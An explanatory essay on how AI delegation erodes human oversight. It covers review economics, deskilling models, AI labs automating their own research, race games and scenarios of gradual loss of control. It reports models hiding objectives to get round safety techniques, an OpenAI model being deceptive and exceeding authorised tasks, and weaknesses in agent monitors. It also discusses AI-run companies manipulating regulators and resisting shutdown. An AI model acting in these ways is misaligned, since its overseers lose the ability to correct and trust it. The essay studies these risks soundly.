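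Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, have argued that effective oversight also becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose that checking a case properly costs a reviewer $1 of effort. The firm can see whether a bad result got through, but not whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus for every case that turns out well. A reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus only if the AI has made a mistake. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus must therefore be at least $1 divided by the AI's error rate, which is $5 when the AI fails 20% of the time and $50 when it fails 2% of the time. Since the firm pays the bonus on every good result, the cost of each error caught rises from $25 (five bonuses of $5) to $2,500 (fifty bonuses of $50).

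The firm could lower this cost by planting errors. If it hides enough known mistakes that one in five cases contains an error, a $5 bonus is enough again, and reviewers get some practice. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) suggests something similar, based on the random extra screening that airports use to keep staff alert. But a firm has to care about real checking to do this, because a rule that merely requires a person's approval costs much less to satisfy.

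Competition adds to the pressure. MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI* describes a book in which Paul Cheek argues that companies fall behind competitors when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently.

### How delegation can become hard to reverse

A worker may also come to rely on AI without any decision by an employer. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who does some tasks alone and delegates the rest. The person's skill $s$, the share of tasks delegated $d$ and the AI's skill $a$ all lie between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation change over time according to

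$$\dot{s} = s(1-s)\big[(1-d)(1-s)-\Delta\,d\,s\big]$$

$$\dot{d} = \kappa\,d(1-d)\big[(1-s)^2-(1-a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation, people improve by doing tasks alone and get worse by delegating, and $\Delta$ sets how strongly delegation erodes skill. The squared terms in the second equation measure the errors of the person and the AI. People delegate more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly they adjust.

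Depending on where they start, the person almost always ends up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything. If $\Delta = 2$ and the person starts with the same skill as the AI, 0.5, they will recover full skill if they begin by delegating less than a third of their tasks, but will end up delegating everything if they begin with more. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is only 11%.

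At first the AI improves the person's results. In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, someone with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, which reduces the average error from 0.36 to about 0.33. Eventually the person delegates everything and the error settles at 0.25, the AI's level. A person working alone would eventually have made almost no errors. An employer who compared results over only the first few months would conclude that the AI was helping.

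The long-term loss depends on the assumption that practice eventually makes people better than the AI. If the AI is better than any person could become, delegating everything to it need not make the work worse, but people would still lose the ability to judge that work. Huang and Vishnoi also meant the model to describe general patterns and did not fit it to data on real workers.

### Skills that no single firm has reason to maintain

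Experienced workers can check AI partly because they once did junior work themselves. Senior lawyers learned by reviewing contracts, and senior data scientists by handling messy data. A firm that automates this work saves money immediately, but much of the cost falls on other firms that would later have hired some of the people it trained. Training therefore has a beneficial externality, so each firm provides too little of it.

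Workers can sometimes solve this by accepting low pay while they learn. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not enough when firms decide whether to automate a whole type of task, because no single worker can offer a pay cut large enough to change the decision.

In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, an economy where people can learn a lot at work may settle into either of two conditions. In the better one, managers use cheap AI to create new kinds of work, and junior staff learn from this work and become managers who create more. In the worse one, which they call a human-capital trap, firms automate most or all junior work and people learn little or nothing. Cheaper AI improves the better condition and deepens the trap. Total output and the lifetime welfare of people starting work are both lower in the trap. But profits are about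 the same in both conditions, so it would be hard to tell from a firm's accounts which one the economy was in.

Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. They have not shown that any real economy is in the trap. They cite evidence that, since late 2022, entry-level hiring has fallen sharply in white-collar occupations exposed to AI, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. This pattern fits their account but has other possible explanations.

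As Kulveit and colleagues warn, the expectation alone that AI will take over a skill can discourage people from training in it, and such forecasts may be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. If they had, and AI had fallen short, hospitals would have had too few radiologists and more reason to rely on imperfect AI.

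A shortage of radiologists would raise their pay and attract new students, so the market could correct a bad forecast. But the students would take years to qualify, and they would need enough experienced people to teach them and hospitals that still want to hire them.

Hiring may already reflect such forecasts. Armstrong and Shah report that companies have slowed hiring of junior software engineers, but cannot tell whether the cause is what AI already does or what employers expect it to do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, also found less hiring, but few layoffs. Experienced staff at these companies can still check the work, so a lack of trained successors would take time to show.

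### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted.

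By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, so the researchers cannot tell how much of it AI caused. The changes had become larger, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, so the increase did not come just from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

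The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more changes in total than before because there were so many more of them. But by a rough calculation from these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

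Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that less human review does not quickly lead to worse software. He and colleagues caution that their measures miss some defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also did not test whether the developers could still find errors without AI. Developers learn how a program works by reviewing each other's code, and the company's target did not count this.

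MIT Sloan's *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* describes a study by Armstrong and Shah of more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Their team interviewed executives, managers and workers between 2023 and 2025. Where companies used generative AI, people did fewer tasks by hand and spent more time supervising. The team found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools helped beginners do work that used to need experience, while only experts could use others safely.

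BMS, a drug company in the study, wanted AI to draft the documents it needs for regulatory approval. The drafts draw on many specialists' knowledge, and a beginner couldn't tell whether they were right. Another company, in finance, worried that its teams were working together less since they had started using AI. When someone asks an AI system instead of a colleague, both people may save time but lose a chance to learn from each other.

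### Loss of skill among doctors and pilots

A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring people's unaided skill than the studies of software and office work, which did not measure it. It covered doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% before they began using AI to 22.4% afterwards.

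That is a loss of about a fifth, and patients could not have noticed it. But the study was observational, and Gan and Gan note that changes in the doctors' effort or the mix of patients could have contributed. Bauer adds that other researchers dispute whether AI caused the fall and that the paper needed a correction.

Older evidence comes from aviation. In a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of manual landing skill than total experience. Simulator studies also found that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. People who supervise AI depend mostly on thinking skills, the kind that held up less well in these studies.

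### The case that business will keep AI under control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more hopeful view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI systems. They argue that businesses have an incentive to control AI well, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. Where this incentive is too weak, regulation can strengthen it. On this view, a firm that removes human checks too early will suffer from the resulting errors, and its rivals will learn from them.

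Several of the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied behaved this way without a regulator having to tell them to. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but did not let it write the answers, because nobody could predict exactly what it would say. An investment firm moved cautiously because errors could make clients lose trust in it. Manufacturers doubted that generative AI could meet their quality standards.

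Liability can strengthen the incentive further, because a firm that must pay for the harm its AI does saves money by keeping people who can catch errors. Bauer adds that liability may help clients find such firms. AI makes everyone's reports and code look equally polished, so clients cannot tell which firms have kept their skills. But a firm whose staff catch more of the AI's mistakes expects to pay fewer claims, so it can afford to promise more compensation than a less skilled competitor. If clients choose the firm that promises more, keeping people skilled becomes profitable.

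This works only if the promise is large enough and a court will enforce it. Suppose a client loses $100,000 but could prove the firm's fault only half the time. A promise to repay the loss is then worth $50,000 on average, so the firm would have to promise $200,000 to cover the client fully. According to Bauer, American courts would probably reject a promise that large as a penalty.

Bauer calculates what share of the range of skill such promises could reveal under different laws. For radiology, the share is 51% in private British practice and 48% under individually negotiated German contracts, but zero in Britain's National Health Service and in the United States. These numbers illustrate the theory and are not estimates of the laws' actual effects.

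Insurance can weaken the incentive to check AI's work. NHS hospitals share the cost of claims, and in Bauer's model a provider with skilled staff pays no less than one without them. Insurance rewards checking if insurers charge less to firms whose staff can still find errors without AI. An insurer that looked only at past claims would have trouble identifying these firms, because a very reliable AI produces few claims until something goes wrong. Insurers would also need to test staff or require proof of practice.

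Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where AI makes frequent mistakes, experts can recognise them, and the firm using the AI bears the consequences. Drafting a drug application currently meets all three conditions. A firm in this position will want people who can check the work, and will probably train or hire them.

These incentives weaken as AI gets better. Once errors are rare, a firm can use automated checks and a few human approvals to control its AI well enough for its customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right that businesses keep AI under control, even though fewer people could tell whether it was. The software company in He and colleagues' study may be an early example, since it gave up much of its human review and saw no drop in its available measures of quality. A firm also has less reason to maintain skills if its errors mainly hurt outsiders who cannot sue, or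 if the people it trains are likely to leave.

### Rules that require practice

In industries where a failure could kill many people, rules set how much workers must practise rather than leaving it to each firm's judgement. In the United States, to fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, practise specified emergencies every year and pass an annual operating test. An operator who works too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

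Such rules apply to every firm, so a company that pays for practice doesn't lose business to rivals that would otherwise skip it. But the rules can still fail to maintain the skill that matters. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after noticing more errors in manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at flying by hand, and could not easily find out how often they practised.

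The European Union's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. As Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

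## AI companies handing research to their own models

The law requires pilots and reactor operators to keep practising, but AI developers can mostly decide how much of their own work people should still do. They have begun to hand over the research that produces their next models, which may be the most consequential work that any firm delegates. If a model that helps to train its successor makes a mistake, or pursues something its developer does not want, the fault may pass into the successor. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI helps to build better AI, which can then help to build the next generation.

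### How much of the research AI now does

The closest outside look at this process is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

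METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate after October 2025, but other analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. As Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, so the later increase may look larger than it is.

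METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the computing power used for experiments matters too. Write $L$ for research labour, whether human or AI, and $C$ for computing power available for experiments. In the model that Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to

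$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Doubling the speed takes about 3.5 times as much labour if $C$ stays the same, but only twice as much if $C$ also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for growth in $C$ brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. But AI may be indirectly responsible for some of that growth too, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power for them.

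In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The figure can still fit with a mere doubling of overall progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may then wait days for computers to run it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, roughly estimates that doubling overall progress would take a tenfold increase in researchers' speed. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code is as good as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

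People still direct the research. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. The company can meet the threshold by observing or expecting such a doubling. On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its first public sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected. Acting on a forecast allows an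 earlier response, because test scores reveal faster research only after it has taken place.

By contrast, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed an unusually high score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

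In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. Research gets harder once people have found the easy ideas, so AI may be doing a lot of useful work while only keeping progress at its old pace.

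### Work that customers do not see

Customers can judge a finished model but not how well anyone understood the research behind it, so they have no reason to complain if the model works. A developer may also use a model internally long before telling the public it exists.

A developer that uses its own model for research has a strong incentive to fix faults that slow the work. An agent that breaks code or invents results wastes expensive computing time. Buck Shlegeris expected companies to use each model to help check the next, and they now do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

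But research can continue at the same pace even when people lose track of how it works. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that research. Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline. The company is therefore delegating some of the work it would use to check whether delegation had gone wrong.

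An AI company that hands research to its own models hopes to gain a lead over its rivals, because the reward goes to whoever is ahead, as in the speed race in finance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to competitors without it. Customers add to the pressure. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, and Mowshowitz links this to a period when its models had fallen behind in practical quality.

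### The race as a game between two firms

Suppose two equally good developers each earn 5 if neither gets ahead. Each can pace itself (keep people in charge of research) or race (hand research to AI as fast as possible). A developer that races while its rival does not takes 3 from that rival. Racing also creates a risk of disaster. In the first version of the game, each developer that races adds 1 to each developer's expected loss. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one developer's result.

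| Risk grows with each racer | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 5 | 1 |
| Developer races | 7 | 3 |

Racing gives a developer 2 more than pacing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had paced. An agreement to pace would not last without a penalty, because each developer could gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would change the outcome. A smaller reward for being ahead could also change it, for example if rivals could copy each advance almost immediately. Recursive self-improvement is likely to increase that reward, since the developer with the best model can use that model to extend its lead.

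Now suppose the danger is greater and one racing developer is enough to cause it. Each developer's expected loss from the danger is then 4, whether one or both of them race.

| One racer is enough | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 5 | −2 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

In this version a developer does best by copying its rival. If both pace, neither has a reason to start racing. But a developer that paces alone loses its position and faces the same danger anyway. Write $q$ for the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is the better choice if

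$$5q-2(1-q) > 4q+1(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q>0.75$$

Inspections could be enough to sustain an agreement between two developers if they make each more than 75% sure that the other will comply. That confidence is harder to reach with more companies. If a developer has four rivals and each is independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that they all do is only about 66%.

Neither table includes what everyone else could lose. That loss will not affect the developers' choices unless a court or a law makes them pay. Even then, a company cannot pay more than it has, and Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

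### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued, much as in the second version of the game, that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

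Anthropic's current policy separates its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Zinner quotes Anthropic as writing of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's own plans at the research threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to watch both staff and AI systems for threats, and testing alignment more systematically. These steps might reveal a problem sooner, but they do not require Anthropic to slow its research.

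Another statement by Anthropic could directly limit delegation. In its amendment of 2 November, the company wrote that it had no plans to let Claude design and build future frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human control, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. This is still only an intention, and Anthropic could revise it, as it revised its promise to pause.

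Critics think Anthropic is helping to cause the race it warns about. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the main complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, from both safety researchers and supporters of faster AI development.

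Much of the disagreement depends on whether a second company joining the race adds to the danger. If it does, a pause by Anthropic would make everyone safer even if its rivals carried on, and Anthropic would be declining to bear the expense. If one company racing is already as dangerous as two, a lone pause would achieve little directly. Even so, a promise to pause that rivals believed could make them more willing to slow down, and dropping it may have made them less willing. But rivals may not have believed the promise for long. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would make a long pause extraordinarily expensive.

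Anthropic has taken one step on its own that might help developers trust one another. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to that of employees. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has close social ties to AI companies and has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it. METR has disclosed such ties, and its November reports publicly criticised Anthropic. But METR's authority is limited. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving capabilities. An evaluator would need such information to tell whether a company was pacing itself.

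### When developers held back

A developer will sometimes give up a planned release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

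With this decision OpenAI kept the promise it had made after the flattering GPT-4o update, that faults in behaviour could block a launch.

Developers have also changed how they train and monitor models. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found some, which customers could not have seen, and OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

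It is harder to tell why the companies acted. Sales probably mattered in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the public had not yet used it, because few businesses would hand work to an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The delay may not have hurt OpenAI much, either, because it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI cited its own standards as the reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much sales influenced the decision. A company that withholds a model from customers may also still use it in research.

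Staff who leave or refuse to help could also give a company reason to avoid unsafe development. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders want development to slow down soon, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people within the company worry about catastrophic risk. Fear of new laws is another plausible motive. But staff pressure and fear of new laws would both be hard to distinguish from a company's own concern about safety, since all three would lead to similar behavior.

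Outside shareholders will have little direct control over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the board. This may protect Anthropic from investor pressure to move faster, but would equally protect it from pressure to be more cautious.

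Securities law has had a clearer effect. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared in the prospectus that it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website.

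Anthropic's voluntary reports had been less forthcoming. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that, in the private version, Anthropic considered an overall factor above 2 plausible, but thought its central estimate of just below 2 was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR (2026) had also found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

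Disclosure to investors also has limits, because a company can describe a risk without publishing the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable in a race, but it means that the people exposed to the danger cannot check how great it is, partly because the same information is commercially valuable.

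### The legal obstacle to slowing down together

If no developer wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly might count as one.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). This may be hard to prove, because executives can express the same opinion without having agreed to anything. But the suit shows that customers may object to restraint as well as to unsafe products.

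An explicit agreement would be easier to challenge in court, and safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected the idea that competition itself could be unreasonable.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would allow developers to discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not have to wait for one. That is true of much useful work. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody's permission to test GPT-6.1 Astra and shelve it. But developers who would slow down only if their rivals did too need a promise from those rivals, and making that promise carries a legal risk.

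Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With an exemption, companies might use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out new competitors. Guidance could reduce the legal risk of sharing test results or accepting common inspections, but it would not stop private customers from suing, and it might not cover a limit on the pace of research. A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal.

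### Why METR judged the current risk to be low

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

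Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

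Anthropic and its competitors are spending money to remove the limits on what models can do. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. A slowdown would give developers more time to improve their safeguards before the models become capable enough to need them.

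## Companies that run without people, and whether their owners stay in control

An AI company that hands its research to its own models still has managers and shareholders. Other companies could hand over more and let AI choose their suppliers, negotiate their contracts and decide what to build. Their shareholders would do no work and make few decisions but would still receive the profits. People disagree about whether owning such companies would be enough to control them.

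### Growth that serves nobody

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an early version of the worry in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company aims at profit, but everyone involved also wants something else. Its inventor believes in technology, its employees have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent buys one of the cars to take a child to football practice.

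The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the employees with robots and the chief executive with a program, because each change makes more money. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The customers are now firms that carry raw materials by lorry. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies, which sell to one another. These companies open mines, build factories and report growth, but nobody benefits.

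Alexander saw reasons to doubt that this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. Later companies sold to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person, and so should every chain of shareholders. But an economy could lose its connection to people by accident. A company that makes mining robots might trade them to a steel company for steel. Both could keep growing through this trade, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

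A chain of customers might also become so long that the people at the end hardly matter. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and a shopper, and each carries out 99% of what its customer wants. Only about 37% of what the shopper wanted would reach the mine. Alexander gave the real example of a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would let traders exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He wasn't sure whose needs that would serve.

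Alexander did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought AI would probably become superintelligent in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario therefore applies only to a slow takeoff.

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) explains how people could keep their shares and still lose control. Trial and error makes AI very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing someone's wealth on paper, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, such as increasing that person's real control over resources.

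Companies that use such AI pursue profit, at first mostly by giving customers what they want, but eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable companies. Some try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers find it easier to convince them that they have succeeded than to bring about the change they want.

Christiano expects people to fix many of these problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning particular abuses, much as the hopeful argument predicts. But he expects that as the economy gets more complicated, people will need AI to find the fixes, and this AI will also learn to pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer. A country that slows down will fall behind economically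 and militarily.

This is Christiano's account of what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want. In the comments, he wrote that in his median outcome researchers succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He added that the period in which people could still change course might look fairly brief to an onlooker. Markets may therefore have little time to correct anything, even without a sudden takeover.

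### The production web

On 31 March 2021 Critch described a longer chain of events in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with an ordinary product, software that studies a company's cash flow, work and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff for them and even settle some disputes. Each handover pays for whoever makes it:

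| What people hand over | Why it pays | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Management decisions | Profits rise, and companies that wait fall behind | Day-to-day control of the company |
| Negotiations between companies | Software closes more deals, faster | Deals slow enough for people to follow |
| Engineering and physical work | Software and robots are quicker and cheaper than staff | The company's need for workers |
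| Payments | Companies no longer wait for banks that people run | Records that regulators could audit |
| Strict national rules (in one variant) | Companies move in, and output and exports boom | The power to demand explanations |

After these steps, a group of companies in materials, construction, property, utilities and manufacturing can operate without outside input. Critch calls this group a production web. Customers have little to complain about because goods are plentiful and very cheap, and former staff have left with generous retirement packages. The companies are also hard to challenge in court, since US antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers.

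Board members gradually lose track of whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

The ending is the same in versions where engineers hand over their work before managers do, or where banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Repairing one AI system or persuading one company to stop would therefore not be enough. Critch wants researchers to make human survival a goal of individual AI systems, reduce the pressure to compete, and find better ways for companies to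 cooperate.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition, the low cost of copying AI, and its lighter regulation compared with human labour would push companies towards running without people. Investors would add to the pressure by favouring businesses that can grow without hiring.

A government could remove AI's regulatory advantage by regulating AI more heavily or making human labour cheaper to employ. AI would still be cheap to copy, because that comes from the technology itself. Competition would also remain unless the same rules applied to most of a company's rivals, which is difficult when the rivals are in other countries.

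The early steps in Critch's story extend what companies already do. The later steps happen only if regulators fail to keep up nearly everywhere and owners accept companies they no longer understand, and it is not obvious why owners would accept that.

### Would the owners' AI have to be misaligned?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would automate as fully, trade as fast and invest as much as the companies in the story, but would also hand over the proceeds when shareholders asked for them. Competition can force a company to produce efficiently without determining who benefits from what it produces. Christiano also asked why an AI chief executive that served its board would not explain to the directors what was going wrong.

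Critch replied that the board might have cancelled the meeting. In his scenario, the directors at first meet regularly with the AI chief executive and correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they choose speed. Each board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but none wants its company to be the only slow one, and antitrust law makes it difficult for the boards to agree to keep meeting.

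Christiano thought an AI was plainly misaligned if it kept its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wanted, because this is exactly the failure that alignment research is meant to prevent. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree. A system could be aligned enough for its owner to keep using it, and its small shortfalls could still add up over millions of decisions.

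They were partly disagreeing about what a word meant. Another commenter suggested that the main question was how hard the board meetings would be. If a few people can correct the AI in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and a law requiring every company to hold such meetings might be enough. If correcting it takes a significant share of the human effort that went into training it, building better AI is a better remedy than such a law.

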